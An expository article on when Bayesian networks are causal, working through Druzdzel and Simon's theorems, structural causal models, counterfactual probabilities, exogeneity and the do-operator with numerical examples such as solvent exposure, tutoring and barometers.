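They also prove a stronger version, which fits individual cases as well as the overall distribution. In the two-node network, when X is true, we draw ε_y at random between 0 and 0.7 if Y is true, and between 0.7 and 1 if Y is false. When X is false, the ranges are 0 to 0.2 if Y is true and 0.2 to 1 if Y is false. Over all the cases, the errors are uniform and independent of X, and the equation for Y is correct every time. We can therefore invent suitable error values after collecting the data, without knowing anything about the influences that the errors are supposed to represent.

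### Different equations for the same table

Equations other than the recipe's can reproduce the same network. In the two-node example, a single error ε_y determines Y whether X is true or false. We could get the same table by using a separate error for each row, so that Y is true if X is true and ε₁ ≤ 0.7, or if X is false and ε₂ ≤ 0.2.

The two versions differ in how individual cases would respond to a change in X. With a shared error, Y is true whatever X is in the 20 percent of cases where ε_y is at most 0.2. In the 50 percent where ε_y is between 0.2 and 0.7, Y is true only if X is true, and in the remaining 30 percent Y is never true. With separate errors, the probability that Y is true whatever X is becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that Y is true only if X is true becomes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

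A third version again uses one error but takes the two ranges from opposite ends of the interval, so when X is false, Y is true if ε_y is above 0.8.

| | Shared error | Separate errors | Opposite ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y true whatever X is | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Y true only if X is true | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Y true only if X is false | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Y never true | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
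| Pr(Y) when X is true | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pr(Y) when X is false | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that Y would have failed without X, given that both occurred | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1 |

All three versions also give the same probabilities under interventions. Forcing X to be true makes the probability of Y 0.7, forcing X to be false makes it 0.2, and forcing Y leaves the probability of X at 0.4.

They differ in how individual cases would respond to a change in X, and therefore in the last row of the table, which answers a *counterfactual* question: how would a case that has already happened have turned out if something had been different? Wang and colleagues call this quantity the probability of necessity.

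To calculate it with a shared error, we start with the fact that X and Y were both true, so ε_y must be between 0 and 0.7. We then keep the error fixed and set X to false. Y is still true only if ε_y is at most 0.2, which covers two sevenths of that range, so Y fails with probability 5/7, or about 0.71. With separate errors, we learn something about ε₁ but nothing about ε₂, so Y fails with probability 0.8. With opposite ends, no error between 0 and 0.7 makes Y true when X is false, so Y is certain to fail.

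Suppose X is exposure to a solvent at work, Y is an illness, and the network describes 10,000 workers. About 2,800 of them were exposed and fell ill. The number of these who would have stayed healthy without the exposure is 2,000 with a shared error, 2,240 with separate errors and 2,800 with opposite ends. The difference could matter a great deal to a court deciding on compensation.

Even a perfect randomised trial could estimate only the 0.7 and the 0.2, not how often the same worker would fall ill both with and without exposure, because each worker is either exposed or not. But the table limits how often this can happen. At most 20 percent of workers would fall ill in both situations, because only 20 percent fall ill without exposure. The probability of necessity must therefore be between 0.71 and 1. Forré and Mooij note that such bounds are typically the best that can be obtained from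 experiments for counterfactual probabilities, and that they tend to be tighter when the system is nearly deterministic.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which an action has no effect on average but a large effect in the individual case. Someone offers a player $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, and the player guesses heads and loses. Either guess wins half the time, so the choice makes no difference on average, but on this occasion tails would have won $10,000. If the organiser instead secretly ignored the guess and flipped a second coin to decide whether to pay, the probability of winning would still be one half for either guess, but changing the guess would have gained the player nothing. The two games have the same probability table but different equations.

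The recipe in Theorem 1 always uses a shared error, which is an assumption about individual cases. In the solvent example, it implies that exposure never prevents the illness, a property statisticians call *monotonicity*. If monotonicity holds and nothing confounds the relationship, the share of workers who fall ill only if exposed is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The assumption is plausible for a solvent, but less so for a drug that cures some patients and harms others.

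A probability table can't justify this assumption, but Druzdzel and Simon's argument doesn't depend on it. They needed equations with the right joint distribution and the right variables in each equation, and all three versions meet both requirements.

### The reversed network has equations too

Theorem 1 applies to every discrete Bayesian network, including the one with the arrow from Y to X. With the numbers used here, that network's equations make Y true if ε_y ≤ 0.4. If Y is true, X is true when εₓ ≤ 0.7; if Y is false, X is true when εₓ ≤ 0.2. These equations give the same four joint probabilities as the original ones.

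For the storm and the barometer, the reversed equations wrongly imply that pushing the needle down raises the chance of a storm. The recipe works equally well for both networks, so being able to write a network as equations is no evidence that its arrows are causal.

Pearl's example of ten coins and a detector makes this even clearer. If we put the detector first in the ordering, the last coin has the detector and the other nine coins as parents. The recipe then gives an equation for how that coin lands, with a threshold for each of the 1,024 combinations of its parents' values. Some of these combinations never occur, so their thresholds can be anything. The equations reproduce the joint distribution exactly, but nobody believes that how a coin lands depends on a detector that responds to it afterwards.

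Druzdzel and Simon compare reversing an arrow to combining the rows of a linear model, as in the version of the road model with two equations added together. Both operations preserve the numerical results but lose information about the mechanisms.

The recipe can represent either direction because it allows equations of any form. Restricting the form can rule out one direction. Wang and colleagues review research on models in which the error is added, so that Y = f(X) + ε with ε independent of X. If f is linear and the error is not Gaussian, or if f is nonlinear, usually no equation of the same form gives X from Y. Such an equation does exist if f is linear and both X and the error are Gaussian.

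Data can therefore favour one direction if the real mechanism has this additive form, which is a strong condition. Wang and colleagues warn that if X affects Z through Y, and both steps are additive but nonlinear, the relationship between X and Z may not be additive when the model omits Y. They suggest treating additive models as approximations because most causal paths have unobserved intermediate variables. The extra information about direction comes from the assumption about form, which isn't part of Theorem 1.

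### Pearl's functional models

Other researchers had already connected networks and equations in a similar way. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, describes a model in which each variable has an equation

$$x_i = f_i(pa_i, \varepsilon_i)$$

where pa_i stands for the values of the variable's parents and the errors are independent. The equations in Theorem 1 have exactly this form. Pearl traces the idea to the structural equations of Sewall Wright, Trygve Haavelmo and Simon, and says that a paper he wrote with Thomas Verma in 1991 adapted it to define probabilistic causal theories. That was two years before Druzdzel and Simon's paper.

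Druzdzel and Simon start with a network and construct equations for it, whereas Pearl starts with functions that are supposed to represent stable mechanisms and derives the network from them. In Pearl's model, the parents of a variable are the variables that take part in its mechanism. In his 1986 procedure for building a network, they only had to produce the right independences. Choosing the parents in the later model therefore introduces causal assumptions before anyone specifies a probability.

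Pearl's functions also differ from the equations that Simon's procedure was designed for, because each function has a fixed output. The threshold equations in Theorem 1 have fixed outputs too. Suppose ε_y = 0.1 in the two-node network. Y is then true whatever X is, so the equation can't be solved for X. Every value of X is consistent with Y being true, and none is consistent with Y being false.

This affects Druzdzel and Simon's reply to the charge of circularity. They replied that a typical equation contains nothing to suggest an asymmetry, but the equations their own recipe produces do suggest one. However, causal ordering uses only the structure matrix of those equations, and no single row of that matrix has a direction.

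### Causal Bayesian networks and structural causal models

Researchers now have separate names for a network that only describes a distribution and a network whose arrows are causal. A *causal Bayesian network* is a Bayesian network with an added assumption about interventions: when someone sets a variable from outside, that variable's table no longer applies, but all the other tables stay the same. A *structural causal model* goes further and specifies a deterministic function for each variable, along with a distribution for the errors. With X as exposure to the solvent and Y as the illness, the three kinds of model can answer different questions:

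| Model | Example of a question it can answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | How likely is it that a worker who is ill was exposed? | 0.7 |
| Causal Bayesian network | How likely would illness be if the employer removed the solvent? | 0.2 |
| Structural causal model | How likely is it that a worker who was exposed and ill would have stayed healthy without the solvent? | 0.71, 0.80 or 1, depending on the functions |

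Wang and colleagues explain that a structural causal model without cycles and with independent errors implies exactly one causal Bayesian network. Conversely, every causal Bayesian network has at least one structural causal model that implies it, and generally many. Forré and Mooij prove a version of the second result that also allows for hidden variables.

These results are stronger than Theorem 1 because the equations match the network under every intervention as well as in the joint distribution. But they assume that the network is causal, whereas Druzdzel and Simon were trying to find conditions under which a network is causal.

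A structural causal model can answer counterfactual questions because its errors can be held fixed. To do this, Forré and Mooij copy every variable except the errors, which both copies share. One copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened, and the modeller intervenes only on the second. The solvent calculation held ε_y fixed in the same way. Sharing the errors assumes that they would have been the same in both situations, which Forré and Mooij call a very strong and typically untestable assumption. A causal Bayesian network usually has no explicit errors for the copies to share.

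The assumption that errors are independent is also stronger than it looks. Wang and colleagues show this by counting, for a model in which a background variable, a treatment and an outcome each have two values. In their running example, these might be a person's education, a job-training programme and employment. A full description of a person has seven yes-or-no entries:

- the person's education;
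- whether they would join the programme at each of the two levels of education;
- whether they would find work in each of the four combinations of education and training.

The joint distribution of seven such entries has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free parameters. If the errors are independent, the three groups of entries are independent of one another, which leaves 1 + 3 + 15 = 19.

To estimate the average effect of the programme, it is enough to assume that, among people with the same education, no unmeasured factor affects both joining and finding work. This assumption leaves 123 free numbers. Assuming independent errors therefore adds 104 restrictions that the estimate doesn't need. Most of them concern what the same person would do in two incompatible situations, so even a randomised experiment can't test them.

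The additional restrictions are sometimes useful. Suppose the programme also raises people's confidence, and we want to know how much it would help if their confidence stayed where it would have been without the programme. We can calculate this from the observed probabilities if we assume independent errors, but the assumptions of a causal Bayesian network alone are not enough.

Chance also has a different meaning in the two kinds of model. In a structural causal model, it represents ignorance about influences that the modeller left out. Druzdzel and Simon describe their error variables the same way. In a causal Bayesian network, chance can be part of the mechanism itself. Theorem 1 can't show which view is right for a particular system, because it supplies an error variable in either case.

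A causal Bayesian network is enough for the problems Druzdzel and Simon had in mind, such as the effect of a seat-belt law or a ban on foods high in cholesterol. These questions are about how policies affect a population, and every set of equations that represents the same causal network gives the same answers to them.

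## The conditions under which a network's arrows are causal

Theorem 1 supplies equations for any discrete Bayesian network, including one whose arrows point the wrong way. Druzdzel and Simon use Theorem 2 to show that Simon's procedure, applied to those equations, recovers the network's graph. Theorem 3 states what must be true of the world for that graph to be causal.

### Theorem 2: each equation determines one variable

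By Theorem 2, the causal graph of any self-contained set of equations has no cycles exactly when the procedure can solve the equations one at a time. Each equation then determines one variable, and the other variables in it are that variable's direct predecessors in the causal ordering.

Simon's procedure never draws a cycle, because it puts variables that have to be solved together into one block. Druzdzel and Simon therefore call a causal graph acyclic if no block has more than one equation. In Fennell's example, if a government sets the price of a good, one equation contains only the price, and the demand equation then determines the quantity sold. In a free market, the supply and demand equations both contain price and quantity, so they form a block of two equations.

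The proof rearranges the structure matrix. Swapping rows or columns only changes the order in which we list the equations or variables, so it doesn't affect the causal ordering. If every block has one equation, some equation must contain a single variable. We move that equation to the top row and its variable to the first column. Once we have solved for this variable, another equation has a single unknown, and we move it to the second row and its unknown to the second column. Continuing in this way gives a *triangular* matrix, which has only zeros above the diagonal.

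For Pearl's lawn, the equations from Theorem 1 give this matrix:

| Equation for | season | rain | sprinkler | wet | slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| season | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | X | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sprinkler | X | 0 | X | 0 | 0 |
| wet | 0 | X | X | X | 0 |
| slippery | 0 | 0 | 0 | X | X |

The X on the diagonal marks the variable that the equation determines. Any X to its left marks a variable that we have already solved for, and the procedure draws an arrow from that variable to the one on the diagonal. Conversely, if each equation determines one variable from earlier ones, there are no larger blocks and so no cycles.

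The same matrix shows why causal ordering returns the network's graph. In a network without cycles, we can always list parents before their children. Theorem 1 gives each variable an equation that contains only that variable and its parents, so the matrix is triangular. The first equation contains only the season, so it must determine the season. The second contains season and rain, but we already have the season, so it must determine rain. The same reasoning applies to every later equation, so each variable gets an arrow from each of its parents and from nothing else.

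Theorem 2, like Theorem 1, applies equally well to a network with its arrows reversed, so it is no evidence that any arrow is causal. It adds that an acyclic graph and its structure matrix contain the same information, so a question about arrows can be restated as a question about which variables belong in which equation.

### Theorem 3: when the graph is causal

Theorem 3 answers that question by referring to mechanisms. A Bayesian network reflects the causal structure of a system if and only if:

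1. each variable with parents, together with those parents, makes up the variables in a separate mechanism of the system; and
2. each root is an exogenous variable.

The proof is short, and only part of it is mathematics.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A set of equations, one for each family, reproduces the network's distribution | Theorem 1 |
| Causal ordering of these equations gives the network's graph | Theorem 2 |
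| The ordering is the real causal structure exactly when the equations are structural and the exogenous variables are truly exogenous | Simon's account of causality |
| This particular network has such equations and such roots | Knowledge of the system |

The first two steps hold for every discrete network. Causation enters in the third step, which Druzdzel and Simon attribute to "the assumptions underlying causal ordering". Someone who rejects Simon's account of causality can accept Theorems 1 and 2 and still reject Theorem 3. The fourth step isn't part of the proof, but applying the theorem requires it.

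Druzdzel and Simon describe the third step in two ways. When they outline the argument, they require only that the system's structural model have the same structure as the equations from Theorem 1, with the same variables in the same equations. In the proof, they require those equations to be a structural model of the system. This is stronger because the equations also include error variables, which Theorem 1 makes independent of one another. The difference doesn't matter in most examples, but it does when two variables have a hidden common cause.

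Both conditions are necessary. Condition 1 excludes d → a ← m, which puts all three variables into one family. But condition 1 doesn't distinguish between d → a → m, d ← a → m and d ← a ← m, which have the same two families with more than one member, so condition 2 is needed to choose among them.

### Testing the conditions on small networks

The seat-belt model, whose graph is d → a → m ← b, meets both conditions. Drinking (d) and accidents (a) belong to the mechanism by which alcohol impairs driving. Accidents, belt use (b) and mortality (m) belong to the mechanism that determines who survives a crash. Drinking and belt use are determined outside the model. The arrows are therefore causal, provided that Druzdzel and Simon have described the real mechanisms correctly. If belted drivers took more risks, for example, the graph would fail condition 1.

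Reversing an arrow in a causal network can merge two mechanisms into one family. Suppose that 20 percent of drunk trips and 5 percent of sober trips end in an accident, and that 10 percent of accidents are fatal. The causal network is a chain from drinking to accidents to deaths. If we reverse its second arrow by Shachter's method, deaths get an arrow from drinking, and accidents get arrows from both drinking and deaths. The new network has the same joint distribution, but the family of accidents now contains all three variables, and no single mechanism does.

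The new network wrongly implies that if doctors saved every victim, the share of drunk trips ending in an accident would fall from 20 percent to 18.4 percent, the share among drunk trips without a death. The share would stay at 20 percent, because doctors treat victims only after the accident has happened.

The size of a network is only weak evidence of such mistakes. The merged network has seven parameters, while the causal one has five. In an example from the LessWrong post *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, a network with two backward arrows and one spurious arrow has only one extra parameter.

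Druzdzel and Simon note that modellers sometimes point an arrow in whichever direction makes the probabilities easier to obtain. For example, a specialist might know from experience that half the patients with swollen ankles have heart failure, compared with 10 percent of the others, and so draw an arrow from swollen ankles to heart failure. If 30 percent of patients have swollen ankles, then 22 percent of all patients have heart failure.

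This network meets condition 1, since a single mechanism connects a failing heart to fluid in the ankles. It fails condition 2, because swollen ankles are a root in the network but not exogenous in the patient. If support stockings prevented all swelling, the network would predict that heart failure would fall from 22 to 10 percent.

The specialist has confused what we learn first with what comes from outside the system. An example from Gonçalves and Porto can lead to the same confusion. They point out that we can use E = mc² to find a particle's energy from its mass or its mass from its energy. But measuring the energy and calculating the mass doesn't make the energy a cause of the mass. An input to a calculation is exogenous in the sense of Theorem 3 only if something outside the system fixes its value.

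Suppose that a storm cuts a building's power half the time, and that a power cut always stops the lift and puts out the lights. If nothing else affects either, a network that leaves out the intermediate variable, the power cut, and has arrows from storm to lift and from storm to lights gives the right probability for each failure during a storm, 0.5. But it treats the two failures as independent given a storm, so it gives a probability of 0.25 that both happen, when the correct figure is 0.5. The two families don't belong to *separate* mechanisms, because they share the process by which storms cut the power.

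Druzdzel and Simon cite a real case of this kind, which Max Henrion described in 1989. An expert found that an early version of a model violated an independence that its graph implied, realised an intermediate variable was missing, and added it. In the storm example, an arrow from lift to lights would also have corrected the probabilities, but it wouldn't have been causal, because stopping the lift doesn't put out the lights.

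The model could leave out the power cut without harm and include only the storm and the lift. The arrow between them would then cover two mechanisms in a row. But modellers can divide almost any mechanism further (alcohol slows reactions, and slow reactions cause accidents), so a very strict reading of condition 1 would disqualify nearly every network.

Dash defines an operation called *aggregation* that helps separate harmless omissions from harmful ones. It removes a variable by substituting its equation into the equations of its children, which preserves the causal links between the remaining variables but also carries over the removed variable's error. If there is only one child, this error becomes part of the child's error, but if there are two, it enters both equations and their errors are no longer independent.

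### A hidden common cause

The same thing happens when the missing variable is a common cause rather than an intermediate one. Suppose that half the pupils in a city have wealthy parents (U). Of these pupils, 80 percent have a private tutor (X), compared with 20 percent of the others. The probability of passing an exam (Y) is

$$\Pr(Y \mid X, U) = 0.2 + 0.3X + 0.4U$$

where X and U are 1 if true and 0 if false. A tutor therefore adds 0.3 to the probability of passing, whether or not the parents are wealthy.

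A modeller who knows nothing about the parents draws a network with a single arrow from X to Y and fills in the tables from data. Half of all pupils have tutors. Since the two groups of parents are equally large, 80 percent of tutored pupils and 20 percent of untutored ones have wealthy parents, so the data give

$$\Pr(Y \mid X) = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.82, \qquad \Pr(Y \mid \text{not } X) = 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

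If the city instead assigns tutors without regard to wealth, half of each group will have wealthy parents, so the 0.8 and the 0.2 in these sums both become 0.5.

| Probability of passing | Observed | If the city decides |
|---|---|---|
| with a tutor | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| without a tutor | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The arrow is right, since tutoring does help pupils pass, but the table overstates the effect by 0.24, or 80 percent. If the city gave all 10,000 of its pupils a tutor, the network would predict 8,200 passes, but only about 7,000 pupils would pass.

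A hidden common cause can even make an effect appear to have the opposite sign. In an example from *Probabilistic Causal Models*, people who take marijuana are more likely to take hard drugs because some people are prone to both. Yet giving someone marijuana might make them less likely to take hard drugs, because the side effects could discourage them or satisfy their curiosity.

If tutoring had no effect, the observed difference would still be 0.24. Theorem 3 excludes an arrow in that case, because no mechanism would lead from tutoring to passing. But it isn't clear that the theorem excludes the original network. In that network, tutoring and passing belong to a mechanism whose error variable represents parents' wealth, among other influences. So condition 1 holds, and whether the theorem excludes the network depends on whether tutoring is exogenous.

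### What "exogenous" has to mean

If an exogenous variable is simply one whose value comes from outside the modelled system, tutoring qualifies, because parents decide on it and they aren't in the model.

*Causal Mechanism-based Model Construction* (Lu, Druzdzel and Leong, 2013) divides exogenous variables into two kinds. Nobody can manipulate a "truly exogenous" variable, such as the outdoor temperature in a model of farming, without changing the boundaries of the system. Somebody can set a "policy variable", such as the temperature in a greenhouse. The distinction is useful for planning, but it doesn't ensure that exogenous variables are unrelated to each other. Tutoring could be a policy variable, and if the city offered tutors mainly to poorer pupils, tutoring and wealth would still be related.

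Pearl describes a stronger definition, the classical requirement that X be independent of all error terms affecting Y. It excludes the tutoring case because tutored pupils are more likely to have wealthy parents, and parental wealth is part of the error in the equation for Y. Blom and colleagues build a similar requirement into their version of causal ordering by defining the exogenous variables, which include the errors, as independent random variables.

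The stronger definition also makes the tables causal. Suppose that the equation y = f(x, ε) describes the real mechanism. The observed probability is then

$$\Pr(Y = y \mid X = x) = \Pr(f(x, \varepsilon) = y \mid X = x) = \Pr(f(x, \varepsilon) = y)$$

The first equality substitutes the equation for Y. The second requires ε to be independent of X. The last expression is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside, so when both equalities hold, observation and intervention give the same table. In the tutoring example, the second equality fails.

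Strengthening condition 2 isn't enough in general, because it applies only to roots. Suppose that a pupil's school affects both tutoring and passing the exam, and that schools are independent of parents' wealth. The network has arrows from school to tutoring, from school to passing and from tutoring to passing. The only root is the school, which is exogenous even in the strong sense. But within each school, wealthier parents still hire more tutors, so the table for passing is still wrong. The graph also implies no independence that the data could contradict, since an arrow joins every pair of variables. Excluding this case requires the errors in all the equations to be independent, including the equations for variables that aren't roots.

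Read literally, Theorem 3 guarantees only the graph. This reading fits the theorem's wording, which refers to the "causal structure" of a system, and the outline of the argument, which compares only structures. The proof makes a stronger claim, that the equations from Theorem 1 must themselves be a structural model. That would guarantee the tables too, because those equations have independent errors. Druzdzel and Simon say that errors are usually assumed to be independent, but they don't list this among the theorem's conditions.

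The omission matters for uses such as the cholesterol ban. If people who eat high-cholesterol foods also smoke more, and the model leaves out smoking, a correct arrow from diet to heart disease isn't enough to forecast how much disease the ban would prevent.

### Can only one graph meet the conditions?

Druzdzel and Simon state that "only one graphical structure" meets the requirements of Theorem 3. This is correct if we hold the variables, mechanisms and exogenous variables fixed. Any two networks that met the conditions would then have the same roots and families, and therefore the same structure matrix, from which the procedure draws only one graph.

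The mechanisms alone don't fix the graph, because the modeller also has to choose the exogenous variables. Lu and colleagues describe a budget-planning model used at Carnegie Mellon University, with 38 core equations and 88 variables. The modeller has to designate 50 of those variables as exogenous before the procedure can find the arrows.

They show how an arrow can reverse using a small part of this model, which contains the number of students, the number of faculty and the ratio between them. If the university sets both numbers, the arrows run from students and faculty to the ratio. If it instead sets the ratio at 10 students per faculty member and hires to maintain it, the ratio becomes exogenous, the number of faculty becomes endogenous, and the arrows run from students and the ratio to faculty. The university then needs 1,200 faculty members for 12,000 students and 1,300 for 13,000.

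The example is less straightforward than it looks, because the equation connecting the three variables is a definition, which nobody could remove or change as they could a clutch. In the second model, the university's hiring policy makes the number of faculty respond to the number of students, and that policy doesn't appear in the first model. The arrow reverses because the university starts to work differently, while the definition stays true in both models.

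Even when only one graph is correct, it can be hard to find out which. Fennell compares two models that have the same variables, coefficients and solutions. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a government announces an official price α and shops charge it, so p = α. In the first model, the quantity sold depends on the shop price, so q = 20 − 2p. In the second, it depends on the announcement, so q = 20 − 2α. If the official price is 5, both models give sales of 10, and if it rises to 6, both give 8. But the shop price causes sales only in the first model, since in the second the announcement causes both the shop price and sales.

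No change in the official price can distinguish these models. We would need a shop that charged a different price from the official one. Theorem 3 doesn't help here, since it guarantees a unique graph only if we already know which variables belong to each mechanism.

### Causal structure relative to a model

Druzdzel and Simon say that causality is "defined within models". Simon had put the point more strongly in 1953, writing that "causal orderings are simply properties of the scientist's model" (quoted in Fennell). Like Hume, he thought that observation reveals only recurring associations, and that the only necessary relationships among variables are logical ones inside a model.

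Theorem 3 requires families to match separate mechanisms "in the system", and its proof requires each exogenous variable to be a "true" one. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the stronger statement that causal order is simply a property of the model. If it were, the network with an arrow from swollen ankles to heart failure would be as good as any other. That network fails the theorem's conditions because its families don't match the mechanisms in the body.

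Whether X is a direct cause of Y depends on which other variables the model includes. *Probabilistic Causal Models* calls X a direct cause of Y if intervening on X can change Y while all other variables in the model stay constant. Suppose we add drivers' reaction times to the road model, and alcohol affects accidents only by slowing reactions. A path through reaction time then replaces the direct arrow from drinking to accidents, but drinking is still a cause of accidents.

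Reversing a causal arrow requires a change in the system, not just in its description. Lu and colleagues give the example of a car whose engine turns the wheels when it drives uphill, but whose wheels turn the engine when it descends in a low gear. The same parts connect the engine and wheels in both cases, but the source of the motion is different. If two modellers disagreed about the direction on a particular stretch of road, at least one of them would be wrong about the car.

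## Predicting the effect of a change in one mechanism

People want to know which arrows are causal mainly so they can predict what happens when someone changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone, as when a law makes seat belts mandatory. To predict the effect, the modeller revises the part of the model that describes the changed mechanism, keeps everything else, and calculates the result. Lu and colleagues call such predictions the main value of structural equation models.

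Dash points out that the alternative is to store the effect of every possible action separately. With 20 two-valued variables, an action can leave each variable alone, make it true or make it false, so there are 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion, possible actions. A network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 160 probabilities to predict the effects of all of them. Using so few probabilities depends on modularity, the disputed assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

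### The do-operator and the truncated factorisation

The *do-operator* represents the simplest kind of change, setting a variable to a fixed value. In a set of equations, do(Xᵢ = a) replaces the equation that determines Xᵢ with Xᵢ = a. In a graph, it deletes every arrow into Xᵢ.

*Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that these two descriptions agree for deterministic models without cycles and with finitely many endogenous variables. Replacing the equations and then drawing the arrows gives the same graph as drawing the arrows first and then deleting some. The theorem applies to graphs that contain only the arrows the functions require, so a modeller who has drawn an unnecessary arrow may get a different graph. The paper also proves that an intervention can affect a variable only if it acts on that variable or one of its ancestors. In the road model, for example, setting mortality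 has no effect on accidents.

In a Bayesian network whose arrows and tables are causal, the do-operator drops one table from the product that defines the joint distribution:

$$\Pr(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid do(X_i = a)) = \begin{cases} \prod_{j \ne i} \Pr(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j) & \text{if } x_i = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the *truncated factorisation*. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* credits it to a 1993 paper by Pearl and gives "manipulation theorem" as another name. It follows directly from the equations because the other variables keep their equations, and therefore their tables, while Xᵢ now equals a with certainty.

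The formula also shows how setting a variable differs from observing it. When we observe that Xᵢ = a, we discard the cases where Xᵢ has another value and divide the probability of every remaining case by the same number, Pr(a). When we set Xᵢ to a, we discard the same cases but divide the probability of each remaining one by Pr(a | parents of Xᵢ), which can differ from case to case. If Xᵢ is a root, the two divisors are equal, so observing and setting give the same predictions.

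To find the effect on a single variable Y that is neither Xᵢ nor one of its parents, we add up the product over all the other variables. The result is

$$\Pr(y \mid do(X_i = a)) = \sum_{p} \Pr(y \mid a, p)\,\Pr(p)$$

where p runs over the values of the parents of Xᵢ. In the tutoring example, where family wealth is the only parent of tutoring, the formula averages the pass rates of tutored pupils from wealthy and other families, 0.9 and 0.5, with equal weights, which gives the correct 0.70.

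If nobody recorded wealth, we can't use this formula. Sometimes the graph still lets us calculate the effect from the observed distribution, and in that case *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) calls the effect *identifiable* from the graph. The effect of tutoring on passing isn't identifiable when wealth, their common cause, is unrecorded.

The idea of striking out an equation is much older than the do-operator notation. Dash credits the operator to Wold's 1954 paper and to a 1992 paper by Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl. In 1960, Wold and the economist Robert Strotz described the same method for systems of economic equations.

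### Seeing a low barometer and forcing one

Suppose air pressure is low on 30 percent of days. It rains on 80 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of other days. A barometer reads low on 90 percent of low-pressure days and 5 percent of other days. The causal network has one arrow from pressure to rain and another from pressure to the barometer reading.

Low readings occur on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5 percent of days. The first column of numbers divides the days into four kinds. The other two columns show how the probabilities change when we see a low reading and when we force one by pushing the needle down.

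| Pressure and weather | Joint probability with a low reading | After seeing a low reading | After forcing a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, rain | 0.2160 | 0.708 | 0.24 |
| low, dry | 0.0540 | 0.177 | 0.06 |
| not low, rain | 0.0035 | 0.011 | 0.07 |
| not low, dry | 0.0315 | 0.103 | 0.63 |
| **Rain in total** | **0.2195** | **0.72** | **0.31** |

We divide the probability in every row by 0.305 when we observe a low reading, but when we force one, we divide the two low-pressure rows by 0.9 and the other two by 0.05. The probabilities of a mistaken low reading therefore grow twentyfold, because the needle now always points to "low", even when the pressure is not low. The chance of rain after forcing is 0.31, the same as before the intervention.

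We can still update on other evidence after an intervention. If we push the needle down and then notice that it is raining, the probability of low pressure rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.31, or 0.77. If we had seen both the low reading and the rain without touching the barometer, the probability would be 0.98.

The network reading → pressure → rain, which has the same joint distribution, would wrongly put the chance of rain after forcing at 0.72.

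*Probabilistic Causal Models* turns this difference into a test. A table describes a causal mechanism if its probabilities are the same whether we observe the parents' values or set them. The table for rain given pressure passes in principle, though nobody can set the pressure over a whole region to check. The table for pressure given the reading fails, because the probability of low pressure is 0.89 when we observe a low reading and 0.3 when we set the reading to low.

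*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* defines an intervention broadly as replacing some of the relationships in a model with others, so an intervention need not fix a value. For example, we could buy a better barometer, which reads low on 99 percent of low-pressure days and 1 percent of the others. We replace the table for the reading and keep the other two tables. It rains as often as before, but the chance of rain after seeing a low reading rises from 0.72 to 0.78.

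To apply any of these calculations, we have to know which change in the model corresponds to the action someone takes. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) study this problem in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. Pushing the barometer's needle to a low reading changes only the mechanism that determines the reading. Carrying the barometer up a mountain also produces a low reading, but mountains often have wetter weather, so the table for rain changes too. If we model the trip as only do(reading = low), the truncated factorisation gives the wrong answer.

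### Which equation does an intervention remove?

The do-operator always removes the equation that determined the manipulated variable. Dash calls this the *arc-cutting* account of manipulation and contrasts it with a *mechanism-altering* account that goes back to Simon's 1953 paper.

The arc-cutting account starts from knowledge of parents and children. Each variable has its own equation, and setting the variable replaces that equation. Simon's account starts from a set of equations that don't belong to particular variables. To set a variable, the modeller adds an equation for it, removes one that no longer holds, and runs the causal ordering procedure again on the new set. Dash defines an operator for this called Alter, which takes a list of equations to delete and a list to add, and the resulting set must be self-contained. The do-operator is the special case in which the deleted equation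 is the variable's own.

In the road model, drunk driving is d = 4, accidents are a = 10 + 3d = 22 and mortality is m = 1 + 0.1a = 3.2. Suppose a government reduces accidents to 13. Adding a = 13 gives four equations for three variables, so one equation must be removed.

| Equation removed | d | a | m | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₂, how alcohol affects accidents | 4 | 13 | 2.3 | a → m |
| e₁, which sets drunk driving | 1 | 13 | 2.3 | d ← a → m |

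The first row gives the do-operator's answer, which would be right if the government required cars to have a device that held accidents at 13 however many drivers were drunk. The second row would be right if the police took drunk drivers off the road until accidents fell to 13. Both actions set accidents to 13 and have the same effect on deaths, but they leave different numbers of drunk drivers.

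We can't remove e₃, the mortality equation, because that would leave three equations in only two variables, d and a. They would also contradict each other, since e₁ and e₂ imply 22 accidents.

Lu and Druzdzel (2001), in *Supporting Changes in Structure in Causal Model Construction*, formalised this kind of choice so that one could use a model to identify which mechanisms might become invalid when someone manipulates a variable, and which variables someone could manipulate to remove a given mechanism.

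If causal ordering solves the equations one at a time, counting equations and variables narrows down which equation to remove when someone sets a variable. The variable's old equation no longer has to determine it, so we can remove that equation or use it to determine one of the variable's parents instead. If we use it for a parent, the parent's old equation becomes spare, and we have the same choice again. We can therefore remove the equation of the variable itself or of any of its ancestors, but no others. Conversely, an equation can become removable when someone sets the variable it determines or any descendant of that variable.

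The modeller has to know how an action works to choose which equation to remove, because counting alone can't determine this. If someone sets mortality in the road model, counting allows us to remove e₁, which gives the arrows m → a → d. These arrows might describe a police force that keeps arresting drunk drivers until deaths reach a target, but they don't describe better ambulances, which reduce deaths without affecting how many people drink.

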